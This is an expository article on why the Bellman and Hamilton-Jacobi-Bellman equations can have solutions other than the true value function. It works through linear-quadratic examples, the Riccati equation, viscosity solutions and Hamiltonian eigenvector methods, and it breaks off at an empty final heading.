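# Undesired solutions of the Bellman equation in value-function learning

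## The Bellman equation, temporal-difference residuals and linear-quadratic control

In optimal control and reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation requires the long-run cost of starting in a given state to equal the cost of the best immediate action plus the long-run cost of the state to which that action leads. Richard Bellman introduced the equation in the 1950s as part of dynamic programming, a method that breaks a long sequence of decisions into single steps. Many learning algorithms now use the equation as a training target. An engineer adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs satisfy the equation at a large sample of states, then derives a controller from the trained network.

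This procedure assumes that any function satisfying the Bellman equation is the one the engineer wants. A short theorem justifies this assumption for systems with finitely many states and discounted costs. But most physical systems have continuous states, and *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) shows that other functions can also satisfy the equation for these systems.

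### States, costs and the value function

The state x is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. A controller chooses an input u, such as the torque at the pivot. The dynamics f then give the next state, x⁺ = f(x, u), in discrete time, or the state's rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, u), in continuous time.

The running cost c(x, u) at each moment is zero or positive and usually grows with the distance from a target state and with the control effort. A policy π gives an input u = π(x) for every state x. In a deterministic system, the policy and the starting state together determine the whole future of the system, and therefore the total cost.

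Discounting gives less weight to costs further in the future. In discrete time, the cost at step k has weight γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In continuous time, the cost at time t has weight e^(−t/τ), where τ is the discount time constant, and a large τ means weak discounting. Control engineers often use no discounting, which corresponds to γ = 1 or an infinite τ. The total cost is then finite only if the state approaches the target fast enough. Doya (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning In Continuous Time and Space*, preferred the discounted form and pointed out that it does not require assuming that the state ends up where the cost is zero.

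The value function V⋆ gives, for each state, the lowest total future cost that any policy can obtain from there:

V⋆(x) = min over all policies of Σₖ γᵏ c(xₖ, uₖ), starting from x₀ = x.

In continuous time, an integral replaces the sum. Reinforcement-learning texts usually maximise reward instead of minimising cost, but a cost is just a negated reward, so their results carry over with "min" in place of "max".

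### The Bellman equation and its continuous-time form

The definition of V⋆ involves an infinite future, which makes it awkward to compute with. Bellman's principle of optimality removes the difficulty: after the first step of an optimal course of action, the remaining steps must themselves be optimal for the state in which the system now is. Suppose the controller applies an input u in state x. It pays c(x, u) at once and arrives in f(x, u), and from there the lowest cost it can still achieve is V⋆(f(x, u)), discounted by one step. The best first input minimises the sum of the two, so

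V⋆(x) = minᵤ [ c(x, u) + γ V⋆(f(x, u)) ] for every state x.

This is the Bellman equation. Its continuous-time counterpart comes from applying the same reasoning to a short interval of length h. The cost over the interval is about h·c(x, u), the discount factor is about 1 − h/τ, and the value at the end of the interval is about V⋆(x) + h (∂V⋆/∂x) f(x, u). Put these into the Bellman equation, subtract V⋆(x) from both sides, divide by h and let h shrink to zero. The result is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, or HJB equation:

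V⋆(x)/τ = minᵤ [ c(x, u) + (∂V⋆/∂x) f(x, u) ].

Without discounting, the left side is zero. The derivation also assumes that V⋆ has a gradient, which is true in the linear-quadratic problems below.

Both equations make sense for any candidate function V, and a function that satisfies one of them at every state is a Bellman solution. The derivation shows that the value function is a Bellman solution, but not that every Bellman solution is the value function. In a familiar and trivial counterexample, adding a positive constant to any solution of the undiscounted equation gives another solution (Bertsekas, 2015, *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming*). The constant is harmless because it doesn't change which input attains the minimum, and requiring V to be zero at the target removes it.

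A candidate function becomes a controller through its greedy policy, which picks the input that minimises the right-hand side:

π(x) = argminᵤ [ c(x, u) + γ V(f(x, u)) ], or in continuous time argminᵤ [ c(x, u) + (∂V/∂x) f(x, u) ].

When V is the value function and the minimum exists, the greedy policy is optimal. In continuous time, the policy depends on V only through its slope, so an error in the slope harms the policy more than an error in the level.

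### The temporal-difference residual and two ways to reduce it

A network with weights w represents a candidate function V(x; w), which will not satisfy the Bellman equation at the start of training. The temporal-difference residual, or TD residual, measures the failure at a state:

δ(x) = minᵤ [ c(x, u) + γ V(f(x, u); w) ] − V(x; w) in discrete time,

δ(x) = minᵤ [ c(x, u) + (∂V/∂x) f(x, u) ] − V(x; w)/τ in continuous time.

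If the residual is zero at every state, V is a Bellman solution. The residual is convenient for training because computing δ(x) requires only one step of the dynamics and no knowledge of V⋆.

Residual descent treats the task as ordinary minimisation. It takes the squared residual as the loss and differentiates it through both places where the network appears. With x⁺ as the next state under the greedy input and α as a small step size, the update in discrete time is

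w ← w + α δ(x) [ ∂V(x; w)/∂w − γ ∂V(x⁺; w)/∂w ].

The semi-gradient update treats the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as a fixed target, although the same network produced it, and moves only the prediction at x:

w ← w + α δ(x) ∂V(x; w)/∂w.

The two formulas differ by a single term. As a result, residual descent performs gradient descent on a fixed loss, while the semi-gradient update need not follow the gradient of any fixed quantity. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) explain in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* that this is because each change of the weights also shifts the target. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to a network "chasing its own tail".

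Doya derived both updates from the continuous-time residual by replacing the time derivative of V with a backward difference over a short interval Δt, which gives a discount factor of 1 − Δt/τ. He also gave a reason to favour the semi-gradient form: information about cost has to pass from later states to earlier ones, but plain descent on the squared residual changes the later estimate as well as the earlier one.

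When the next state is random, the square of a residual computed from one sampled transition is too large on average, because it includes the variance of the target. Residual descent therefore needs two independent samples of the next state to get an unbiased gradient. This problem disappears in deterministic systems, where both samples would be the same, but another remains. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, show that, for finite problems with linear approximation, choosing the best action makes the squared-residual loss non-convex and non-differentiable at some points. For a fixed policy, the same loss is a convex quadratic.

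### Why finite problems have one solution

Trust in the Bellman equation goes back to a theorem about finite problems. Let a system have finitely many states and finitely many actions, possibly with random transitions, and let γ be below one. The Bellman operator T turns a candidate function V into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

(TV)(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + γ E V(s⁺) ],

where E is the average over the next state s⁺. A Bellman solution is a function that T leaves unchanged. Value iteration starts from any function V₀ and applies T repeatedly: V₁ = TV₀, V₂ = TV₁ and so on. Write ‖V − W‖ for the largest gap between two functions V and W at any state. The theorem is that T is a contraction: it shrinks this gap at least by the factor γ. It follows that the equation has exactly one solution and that value iteration converges to it.

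1. In a state s, let a be the best action for W. Using a for V as well can only raise V's right-hand side, so (TV)(s) − (TW)(s) ≤ γ E[V(s⁺) − W(s⁺)] ≤ γ‖V − W‖.
2. Exchanging V and W gives the same bound for the opposite difference, so ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖.
3. Two solutions would satisfy ‖V − W‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖, which forces the gap to zero; and setting W = V⋆ and applying T a total of k times gives ‖Vₖ − V⋆‖ ≤ γᵏ‖V₀ − V⋆‖.

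Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for functions of both state and action and use it to bound the number of rounds value iteration needs. With discount factor γ, value iteration reaches an accuracy ε within log(initial error/ε)/(1 − γ) rounds. For γ = 0.99, reducing an error of 100 to 0.01 takes at most about 920 rounds, whatever the starting function.

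The contraction also justifies training on the residual. By the triangle inequality, ‖V − V⋆‖ ≤ ‖V − TV‖ + ‖TV − TV⋆‖, and the last term is at most γ‖V − V⋆‖. Rearranged, this reads

‖V − V⋆‖ ≤ (largest residual)/(1 − γ).

A small residual at every state therefore guarantees a nearly correct value function, though the guarantee weakens as γ approaches one. At γ = 0.99, the value function can be off by as much as 1 even if the largest residual is 0.01. Lee and Yang prove a similar bound for the sum of squared residuals.

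The argument requires both discounting and a finite number of states. With γ = 1, the gap between two functions need not shrink. With infinitely many states, the largest gap can be infinite, and then the inequality in the third line no longer forces two solutions to agree. Linear-quadratic control usually lacks discounting and always has infinitely many states.

### The linear-quadratic problem

In a linear-quadratic problem the dynamics are linear and the running cost is quadratic:

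dx/dt = Ax + Bu, c(x, u) = xᵀQx + uᵀRu.

For n state variables and m inputs, the n × n matrix A describes how the system moves without input, and the n × m matrix B describes how the inputs affect it. The symmetric matrices Q and R set the penalties for being away from the target x = 0 and for effort, respectively. R must be positive definite so that every nonzero input is penalized. The optimal controller for this problem is the linear quadratic regulator, which Tedrake (2009), in *Analytical Optimal Control with the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Sufficiency Theorem*, calls "the most important and influential result in optimal control theory". The problem is also a good test for learning methods because one can solve it by algebra and compare the trained network with the answer.

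Doubling the starting state and every input doubles the whole trajectory and quadruples its cost. The value function, where it is finite, must therefore scale as the square of the distance from the target, which suggests the guess

V(x) = xᵀPx, with P a symmetric n × n matrix.

The gradient of this function is 2Px. In the undiscounted HJB equation, the terms that contain u are uᵀRu + 2xᵀPBu. They are smallest at u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx, which is the greedy policy, and their minimum is −xᵀPBR⁻¹BᵀPx. What remains is a quadratic expression in x that has to vanish for every x, and this happens exactly when its matrix is zero:

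AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0.

This is the Riccati equation. It replaces a condition on an unknown function at infinitely many states with n(n + 1)/2 quadratic equations in the same number of unknown entries of P. Discounting adds only the term −P/τ on the left, which is equivalent to replacing A with A − I/(2τ), where I is the identity matrix.

The smallest case has one state variable and one input, with every coefficient equal to one:

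dx/dt = x + u, c(x, u) = x² + u², V(x) = px².

It is one coordinate of a two-dimensional example in You and colleagues, where A, B, Q and R are all identity matrices. Without control the state grows like eᵗ, so the input has to work against the system's own motion. The HJB equation becomes 0 = minᵤ [ x² + u² + 2px(x + u) ]. The minimum lies at u = −px, and substituting it leaves

1 + 2p − p² = 0.

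The roots are p = 1 + √2, about 2.414, and p = 1 − √2, about −0.414. Both satisfy the HJB equation exactly at every x. For other values of p, the residual is (1 + 2p − p²)x², which equals [2 − (p − 1)²]x², so two values of p equally far from 1 have the same residual. For instance, the residual is 0.04x² at both p = 2.4 and p = −0.4.

These numbers are for the continuous-time problem. If x + u were the next state rather than the rate of change, the same cost would give p² − p − 1 = 0, whose roots are (1 ± √5)/2.

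### Two meanings of "stable"

Control engineers and machine-learning researchers use "stable" for different things. In control, it describes the closed-loop system, which is the system when a given policy chooses its inputs. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, gives the example of a pendulum whose controller should make the upright position globally stable, so that the pendulum ends up there from any starting state. A Bellman solution is stabilising if its greedy policy brings the state to the target.

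In machine learning, training is called stable if the weights settle and unstable if they oscillate or grow without limit. Murphy recounts a standard example of instability, due to Leemon Baird, with seven states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and zero reward everywhere. The correct value function is zero, and a linear approximator with eight weights can represent it exactly. Yet the semi-gradient update makes the weights diverge to infinity when the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. Settai and colleagues prove that sufficient noise and regularisation can restore convergence for very wide two-layer networks, though this introduces a bias, which they bound. A solution is attracting if the learning algorithm returns to it after a small disturbance.

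The same Bellman solution can be attracting for one algorithm and repelling for another, but whether it is stabilising depends only on the controlled system and the greedy policy. A smooth training curve is evidence only about the weights. Even a network with zero residual can yield a controller that makes the system diverge, and in experiments by You and colleagues, networks trained to a small residual produced controllers that failed.

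## Why the Bellman equation can have solutions that are not the value function

The Bellman equation covers a single step, but the value function measures the cost of a whole trajectory. Getting the total cost from the equation requires applying it repeatedly along the trajectory, which always leaves a term that depends on the function's value at the last state reached. If that term does not approach zero as the trajectory gets longer, a function can satisfy the equation at every state and still give the wrong cost.

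### Applying the equation along a trajectory

Let V be any Bellman solution, and let its greedy policy choose the inputs from a starting state x₀. The greedy input attains the minimum in the equation, so V(x₀) = c(x₀, u₀) + γV(x₁). The same equation at x₁ replaces V(x₁) with c(x₁, u₁) + γV(x₂), and after N such substitutions

V(x₀) = [cost of the first N steps, discounted] + γᴺ V(x_N).

In continuous time, the HJB equation implies that e^(−t/τ) V(x(t)) falls at exactly the rate at which discounted cost accumulates. Integrating from 0 to T gives

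V(x₀) = [discounted cost up to time T] + e^(−T/τ) V(x(T)).

As the horizon grows, the bracketed term approaches the true total cost of the policy. V(x₀) therefore equals that cost only if the discounted value of V at the end of the trajectory tends to zero.

Any other policy may choose inputs that do not attain the minimum, so the equals sign becomes "less than or equal to". If the leftover term also vanishes under every policy with finite cost, then no policy can cost less than V(x₀), and V is the value function. Economists call this kind of requirement a transversality condition. Bertsekas (2017), in *Abstract and Semicontractive DP*, builds a general theory on the same idea. He calls a policy regular, relative to a class of functions, if adding any function from the class as a final cost does not change the policy's total cost in the long run.

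### The leftover term in one dimension

The Bellman equation for the one-dimensional problem with dx/dt = x + u and running cost x² + u² has two quadratic solutions, 2.414x² and −0.414x². You et al. do not work out the leftover terms for these solutions, but a reader can do so with a calculator.

For V(x) = −0.414x², the greedy input is u = 0.414x, which pushes the state in the direction it is already diverging. The closed-loop system is dx/dt = 1.414x, so from x₀ = 1 the state is e^(1.414t) and the running cost is 1.172e^(2.828t). The cost up to T = 1 is about 6.59. By then x² has grown to 16.92, so the leftover term is −0.414 × 16.92, or about −7.01. Their sum is −0.414, which equals V(1), as the equation requires.

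| Horizon T | Cost so far, V = −0.414x² | Leftover term | Cost so far, V = 2.414x² | Leftover term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.594 | −7.008 | 2.2715 | 0.1427 |
| 2 | 118.153 | −118.567 | 2.4058 | 0.0084 |
| 3 | 2005.606 | −2006.020 | 2.4137 | 0.0005 |

With the stabilising solution, the accumulated cost settles at 2.414 and the leftover term disappears. With the other solution, the accumulated cost and the leftover term grow without limit in opposite directions, while their sum stays at −0.414. The Bellman equation therefore holds at every step, even though the true cost of the policy is infinite.

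A negative value should raise suspicion here, since no policy can have a negative total cost when every running cost is positive. But an undesired solution can still be positive everywhere an engineer checks. Without discounting, 5 − 0.414x² satisfies the same equation and has the same greedy policy, and it is positive for every x between −3.47 and 3.47.

### Discounting does not remove the undesired solution

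Discounting multiplies the leftover term by e^(−T/τ), so one might expect it to kill the term. In linear-quadratic problems it does not. Discounting only replaces A with A − I/(2τ) in the Riccati equation, as You and colleagues prove by substitution, and a change of variables shows why. Let z = e^(−t/(2τ)) x and v = e^(−t/(2τ)) u. Then

e^(−t/τ)(xᵀQx + uᵀRu) = zᵀQz + vᵀRv, and dz/dt = (A − I/(2τ))z + Bv.

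The discount now appears as extra damping in the dynamics instead of as a factor in the cost. The leftover term e^(−T/τ) xᵀPx equals zᵀPz at time T, so we need to check whether z goes to zero.

If the inputs can influence every direction of motion (controllability) and every direction affects the cost (observability), z decays to zero under only one of the solutions. Under any other solution, z grows from almost every starting state. Since x = e^(t/(2τ)) z, the state x then grows so fast that its cost increases despite the discount.

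In the one-dimensional problem, the discounted equation is 1 + (2 − 1/τ)p − p² = 0, and the closed-loop system is dx/dt = (1 − p)x. The discounted cost stays finite only if the growth rate 1 − p is below 1/(2τ). Three values of τ show the pattern:

| Discount time constant τ | Limit on growth rate, 1/(2τ) | Value function: p | Growth rate | Undesired solution: p | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
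| infinite | 0 | 2.414 | −1.414 | −0.414 | 1.414 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.618 | −0.618 | −0.618 | 1.618 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.414 | 0.586 | −2.414 | 3.414 |

Stronger discounting raises the limit, but it makes the undesired policy diverge faster still. It also weakens the optimal policy, which lets the state diverge when τ is below 0.5 because distant costs then carry too little weight to be worth preventing. You et al. make the general point that a discounted problem has at most one solution with a stable closed-loop system, and that it has one only if τ is large enough.

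### Continuous states are not the cause

You et al. write that uniqueness "fails to hold" in continuous state spaces, and their proofs support this for linear systems. But the contrast with finite problems is misleading as an explanation, because the argument for uniqueness does not depend on whether the state space is continuous.

Suppose that γ is below one, that |V| never exceeds some number M, and that no policy can take the state out of the region where the equation holds. The leftover term is then at most γᴺM in size, which tends to zero as N grows under every policy. The equation therefore has exactly one bounded solution, whether the region contains finitely many states or a continuum. You et al. cite earlier work by Dimitri Bertsekas and Steven Shreve that establishes uniqueness in continuous spaces under regularity conditions.

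Linear-quadratic control violates the boundedness assumption because x² grows without limit. Economists had faced the same problem. In *Quadratic Dynamic Programming*, Montrucchio and Uberti (2000) note that the standard contraction theorem does not apply to quadratic problems, because the returns are unbounded. They obtain convergence results by using a different measure of distance between functions.

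Every candidate function is bounded on a finite training region, but the state may leave that region. You et al. drew their training states from the square that runs from −2 to 2 in each coordinate. In the one-dimensional problem, the undesired policy takes the state from x = 1 past x = 2 in about 0.49 time units. After that, the leftover term depends on values of V that no training sample covers. If the state had to stay between −2 and 2, the undesired solution would not satisfy the undiscounted HJB equation at the edge. At x = 2, only inputs of −2 or less would be allowed, and the minimum in the equation for V = −0.414x² would be 8 instead of 0.

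Finite problems, conversely, can have infinitely many solutions when there is no discounting. Bertsekas (2017), in *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, gives an example with a single state besides the target. In state 1, the controller can stay where it is for free or move to the target at a cost b > 0. With a value of zero at the target, the Bellman equation is

J(1) = min(b, J(1)).

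Suppose a controller in state 1 can stay at no cost or move to a target at cost b > 0. Without discounting, the Bellman equation is J(1) = min(b, J(1)), which every number from 0 to b satisfies. The optimal cost is 0, because the controller can stay in state 1 forever, but expanding the equation along that policy leaves the term J(1) at every horizon. A discount factor γ below one would change the equation to J(1) = min(b, γJ(1)), whose only solution is 0. Policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's cost and switching to the greedy policy for that cost, can also fail here. Bertsekas showed in 2015 that if it starts from the policy of moving to the target, it finds J(1) = b. Staying and moving then have equal computed costs, so it may stop with a suboptimal policy.

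The same defect occurs in planning with temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "visit the charging station again and again". A common method turns such a rule into rewards. In each accepting state, meaning a state that the system must visit infinitely often, the system earns 1 − γ_B and later rewards are discounted by the factor γ_B. In all other states the reward is zero and the discount factor is γ, which several research groups had set to one. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, give an example with three states. From the first state, one action leads to an accepting state and another to a dead end, and the system stays forever in whichever it reaches. The accepting state has value 1. With γ = 1, the equation only requires the dead end's value to equal itself. The correct value is 0, but 2 also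 satisfies the equation, and a planner that used 2 would choose the dead end because it maximises value.

Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the Bellman equation has a unique solution if γ is below one. If γ equals one, the solution is unique once the values are set to zero in every group of states that the system can never leave and that contains no accepting state. The equation for a fixed policy involves no minimisation over actions, so non-uniqueness does not depend on the choice of the greedy action.

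*Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* by Bertsekas attributes these undesired solutions partly to badly behaved policies, such as those with zero-length cycles in shortest-path problems and unstable ones in linear-quadratic problems. In both cases, a policy can run forever without reaching the goal state. Physical control problems are especially prone to this because unstable motion and unbounded costs are common in them.

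### When the value function is the undesired solution

So far, the right answer has been the value function. There are problems in which an engineer would not want it. Bertsekas (2018), in his journal article *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, considers the discrete-time system

x⁺ = gx + u, with g > 1 and running cost u².

The cost penalises effort but not distance from the target. Doing nothing is therefore free, the value function is zero everywhere, and the optimal policy u = 0 lets the state grow by the factor g at every step. For V(x) = Px², the Bellman equation reduces to

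P = g²P/(P + 1),

whose roots are P = 0 and P = g² − 1. The second root has a clear meaning too: (g² − 1)x² is the lowest cost that any stable linear policy can achieve.

With g = 2, the roots are 0 and 3. The greedy policy for P = 3 is u = −1.5x, which halves the state at every step. From x₀ = 1, this policy costs 2.25 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 3, so P = 3 is the correct cost of its own greedy policy. The leftover term vanishes under that policy but equals 3 × 4ᴺ under u = 0, which explains how a lower-cost policy can exist. Value iteration from P = 1 gives 2, 2.67, 2.91 and 2.98, approaching 3. It reaches the optimal cost only if it starts exactly at zero.

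Bertsekas credits Rudolf Kalman with observing in 1960 that an optimal policy need not be stable. The classical theory of the linear quadratic regulator excludes such cases by assuming that some linear policy stabilises the system, and that the state cannot grow without bound while the input and the part of the state that the cost penalises both go to zero. Under these assumptions, the discrete-time Riccati equation has exactly one positive semidefinite solution (one whose quadratic form is never negative), and that solution is optimal and stabilising.

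A small penalty on the state is enough to make the value function and the stabilising solution agree again. If the running cost becomes u² + δx², the equation for g = 2 is P² − (3 + δ)P − δ = 0. For δ = 0.01 its roots are 3.013 and −0.003, the second of which was zero without the penalty. The optimal cost from x₀ = 1 jumps from 0 to about 3. You et al. penalise every state variable in their linear example, so its value function is the stabilising solution.

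### Classes of functions with only one solution

Bertsekas extends this remedy to nonlinear systems with nonnegative costs and a target where the state can stay at no cost. He chooses a penalty function that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, then adds it, multiplied by a small positive number δ, to the running cost. A policy is stable relative to that penalty if its original cost and its total penalty are both finite. As δ shrinks to zero, the optimal cost of the penalised problem tends to the lowest original cost among stable policies, and this limit satisfies the original Bellman equation. Different penalties require the state to approach the target at different speeds, so they can lead to different solutions.

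All the solutions that are nonnegative and zero at the target lie between two extremes. The unrolled equation shows why, at least when the minimum exists:

- For a nonnegative V, the leftover term cannot be negative. V is therefore at least the cost of its greedy policy, which is at least V⋆.
- A policy that reaches the target in finitely many steps has a leftover term of exactly zero from then on. V is therefore at most the cost of any such policy.

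The smallest solution is thus the value function, and Bertsekas proves that the largest is the best cost among policies that reach the target in finite time. In the two-state example these are 0 and b, with a continuum of solutions between them. If the smallest and largest solutions are equal, the solution is unique. This happens in discrete-time linear-quadratic problems that are controllable and observable. The optimal policy there approaches the target without ever reaching it, but policies that do reach it can have costs arbitrarily close to the optimal cost.

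This theorem is consistent with the result of You and colleagues because Bertsekas considers only nonnegative functions, which excludes −0.414x². A generic network can represent functions of either sign, so training it on the Bellman equation involves searching a larger class than the theorem covers. Requiring V to be zero at the target also matters because it rules out functions such as 5 − 0.414x², which are positive only near the target.

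Sign and stability do not rule out every undesired solution. In another of Bertsekas's examples, the controller can stop at any state x for a cost of 1, or move to x/2 for a cost of |x|. Every policy brings the state to the target, because even one that never stops keeps halving the state. The value function is the smaller of 1 and 2|x|, but the function that is zero at the target and 1 everywhere else also satisfies the equation. Its leftover term stays at 1 as the state approaches the target, because the function jumps there. On the real line, two more solutions equal the value function on one side of the target and 1 on the other. Requiring V to be continuous at the target excludes all three.

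For this reason, Bertsekas's uniqueness result for stable policies requires V to tend to zero along the trajectories of every stable policy. Among functions that meet this condition and are at least as large as the best cost over stable policies, that best cost is the only solution, and value iteration converges to it from any of them. *Noncontractive Models*, a chapter of his monograph on abstract dynamic programming, shows that value iteration converges to the value function V⋆ from any starting function between V⋆ and a constant multiple of it. When V⋆ is zero, as in the example with cost u², that range contains only the zero function.

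### Solutions with kinks

The HJB equation has another source of extra solutions. True value functions can have kinks, for instance where two routes around an obstacle are equally good, so they may not have a gradient everywhere. Requiring the equation to hold only almost everywhere, meaning at all points except a negligible set, allows for these kinks but also admits functions that are not the value function.

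The problem dx/dt = x + u again provides an example that a reader can check. After minimisation over u, its undiscounted HJB equation is

x² + V′x − (V′)²/4 = 0,

where V′ is the slope of V. At each x this is a quadratic equation for the slope, with roots 4.83x and −0.83x. A function with kinks can switch from one root to the other wherever it likes. Consider the function

V(x) = −0.414x² for |x| ≤ 1, and V(x) = 2.414x² − 2.828 for |x| > 1.

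The function V is continuous and satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere except at x = 1 and x = −1, where it has sharp valleys. The greedy policy moves the state toward the nearer valley unless the state starts exactly at zero. Once there, the state stays, so the system spends almost all its time at a point where the equation fails. Holding the state there costs at least 2 per unit of time, forever, while V does not change.

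Viscosity solutions, which Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced in 1983, exclude such valleys by testing the kinks as well. V has no slope of its own at a kink, so the test uses the slopes of smooth functions that touch V there. The slope of a function touching from below must make the minimum in the undiscounted HJB equation zero or negative, and the slope of one touching from above must make it zero or positive. At the valley at x = 1, a function touching from below can have any slope s between −0.83 and 4.83. The minimum is 1 + s − s²/4, which is positive for every slope strictly between these limits, so the valley fails the test. For s = 2, the minimum equals 2, the cost of holding the state still.

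The name comes from another way to select the same solution. A little random noise in the dynamics adds a small multiple of the second derivative V″ to the equation, like the viscosity term in the equations of fluid flow. On a rounded peak, V″ is negative and can balance the remaining terms, which are positive, but in a rounded valley V″ is positive too, so the sum cannot be zero. Functions with valleys of this kind also fail to satisfy the discrete-time Bellman equation. For the function above and a short time step h, the two sides of that equation differ by about 2h at x = 1.

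You et al. list viscosity solutions among the common remedies for value functions that are not smooth. They also cite Arkadiusz Misztela, who found two distinct semicontinuous solutions of one HJB equation, and Yuhki Hosoya, who found infinitely many in a special class of such equations. With discounting, bounded costs and mild continuity conditions, there is only one bounded viscosity solution. But the viscosity test doesn't rule out solutions with a leftover term that grows. The function −0.414x² passes because it is smooth and satisfies the equation at every point. A function that equals 2.414x² up to |x| = 1 and 2.828 − 0.414x² beyond also passes, because its kinks are peaks. Its greedy policy brings the state to the target from any start with |x| < 1 and makes it diverge from any start with |x| > 1.

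## How many solutions a linear-quadratic problem has, and how many are stable

The one-dimensional problem has two quadratic Bellman solutions, one of which is stabilising. The number of solutions usually grows quickly with the number of state variables, and a drone or a robot arm has several. Control theorists can find all the quadratic solutions, and identify which are stabilising, by turning the Riccati equation into an eigenvalue problem.

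### Turning the Riccati equation into an eigenvalue problem

Write S for BR⁻¹Bᵀ. The undiscounted Riccati equation is then AᵀP + PA − PSP + Q = 0, and the greedy policy gives the closed-loop system dx/dt = (A − SP)x. The term PSP makes the equation nonlinear. To get around this, follow a second vector y = Px alongside the state. It equals half the gradient of V. Under the greedy policy, x and y together obey linear equations that do not contain P:

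dx/dt = Ax − Sy

dy/dt = −Qx − Aᵀy

The equation for x is the system's own dynamics with the greedy input u = −R⁻¹Bᵀy. The equation for y follows from the Riccati equation, which says that P(A − SP) = −Q − AᵀP. The coefficients form the Hamiltonian matrix, which has 2n rows and 2n columns. Written row by row, it is

H = [ A, −S ; −Q, −Aᵀ ].

A subspace is invariant under H if H maps every vector in it to another vector in it. The pairs (x, Px) form an n-dimensional subspace, and P solves the Riccati equation exactly when this subspace is invariant. Finding solutions therefore takes four steps:

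1. Compute the 2n eigenvalues of H and their eigenvectors.
2. Choose n of the eigenvectors. Together they span an invariant subspace.
3. Write them side by side as the columns of a matrix. Call its upper half P1 and its lower half P2, each of size n × n.
4. If P1 is invertible, P = P2 P1⁻¹ solves the Riccati equation.

Multiplying by P1⁻¹ changes the subspace's basis but not the subspace. The upper half becomes the identity matrix and the lower half becomes P, so the subspace consists of pairs (x, Px), as required.

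For the one-dimensional problem, H = [ 1, −1 ; −1, −1 ]. Its eigenvalues are −√2 and √2, with eigenvectors (1, 2.414) and (1, −0.414). Here P1 and P2 are single numbers, and their ratio for each eigenvector gives one of the two known solutions. Kučera states in the handbook chapter *Riccati Equations and their Solution* that every solution arises in this way. When H has fewer than 2n independent eigenvectors, the method also uses generalised eigenvectors.

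### Why only one choice is stabilising

The eigenvalues chosen in step 2 become the eigenvalues of the closed-loop system, so they set the rates at which it grows or decays. Suppose (x, y) is one of the chosen eigenvectors, with eigenvalue λ. Since y = Px, the upper half of the eigenvalue equation for H is (A − SP)x = λx, so x is an eigenvector of the closed-loop matrix with the same λ.

These rates are eigenvalues of H and come in pairs, λ and −λ, because swapping the two halves of H and reversing the signs in one of them produces a symmetric matrix. You and colleagues also prove that no eigenvalue lies on the imaginary axis if the system is controllable and observable. An eigenvector with such an eigenvalue would describe an undamped oscillation that either does not affect the cost or cannot be influenced by the inputs. Exactly n eigenvalues therefore have negative real parts, and the closed-loop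 system is stable only if the designer picks all of them.

This shows that at most one choice works. That choice yields a solution only if P1 is also invertible, which You et al. assume without checking. Chen and Huang (2018) show in *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Control* that the stable choice gives an invertible P1 and a real, symmetric P, provided that some linear policy stabilises the system and H has no eigenvalues on the imaginary axis.

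Numerical software relies on this fact. *A Multishift Algorithm for the Numerical Solution of Algebraic Riccati Equations* (Ammar, Benner and Mehrmann, 1993) lists several methods that compute the stable subspace directly. One of them, the Schur vector method, takes on the order of n³ operations. Such a solver sorts the eigenvalues by sign, so it doesn't have to search through the undesired solutions. Training a network on the TD residual doesn't include this sorting step.

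The discrete-time construction differs only in details. Eigenvalues come in pairs λ and 1/λ, and a closed-loop system is stable if all its eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle. The version in You and colleagues also requires A to be invertible. For x⁺ = x + u with cost x² + u², the two solutions p = 1.618 and p = −0.618 multiply the state at each step by 0.382 and 2.618 respectively, which are reciprocals.

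### The claim of at least C(2n, n) solutions

There are C(2n, n) = (2n)!/(n!)² ways to choose n eigenvectors from 2n. You et al. conclude that the Riccati equation has at least this many solutions when the system is controllable and observable and H is diagonalisable. This number grows like 4ⁿ/√(πn), but only one solution is stabilising. They call this imbalance a "curse of dimensionality in solution space".

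The conclusion about stability is correct, but the count is wrong. Kučera gives the same binomial coefficient as the maximum number of solutions in a typical problem, not the minimum. A choice of eigenvectors gives no solution if P1 is singular, which can happen even in very simple systems.

Take A = diag(1, 2), the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, and let B, Q and R be identity matrices. This system meets all the conditions above. The eigenvalues of H are ±√2 and ±√5, so there are six ways to choose two eigenvectors:

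| Chosen eigenvalues | P | Closed-loop system |
|---|---|---|
| −1.414 and −2.236 | diag(2.414, 4.236) | stable |
| −1.414 and 2.236 | diag(2.414, −0.236) | x₂ diverges |
| 1.414 and −2.236 | diag(−0.414, 4.236) | x₁ diverges |
| 1.414 and 2.236 | diag(−0.414, −0.236) | both diverge |
| −1.414 and 1.414 | none, P1 is singular | – |
| −2.236 and 2.236 | none, P1 is singular | – |

Both eigenvectors for ±1.414 involve only the first coordinate, so choosing that pair makes the second row of P1 zero. Choosing the pair for ±2.236 makes the first row zero. Neither pair gives a solution, so the Riccati equation has four solutions here, not six. The count also follows without the Hamiltonian matrix, because the two coordinates do not interact and each has two solutions, giving 2 × 2 = 4. By the same reasoning, a problem made up of n separate one-dimensional problems has 2ⁿ solutions.

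### Why a non-symmetric matrix does not count

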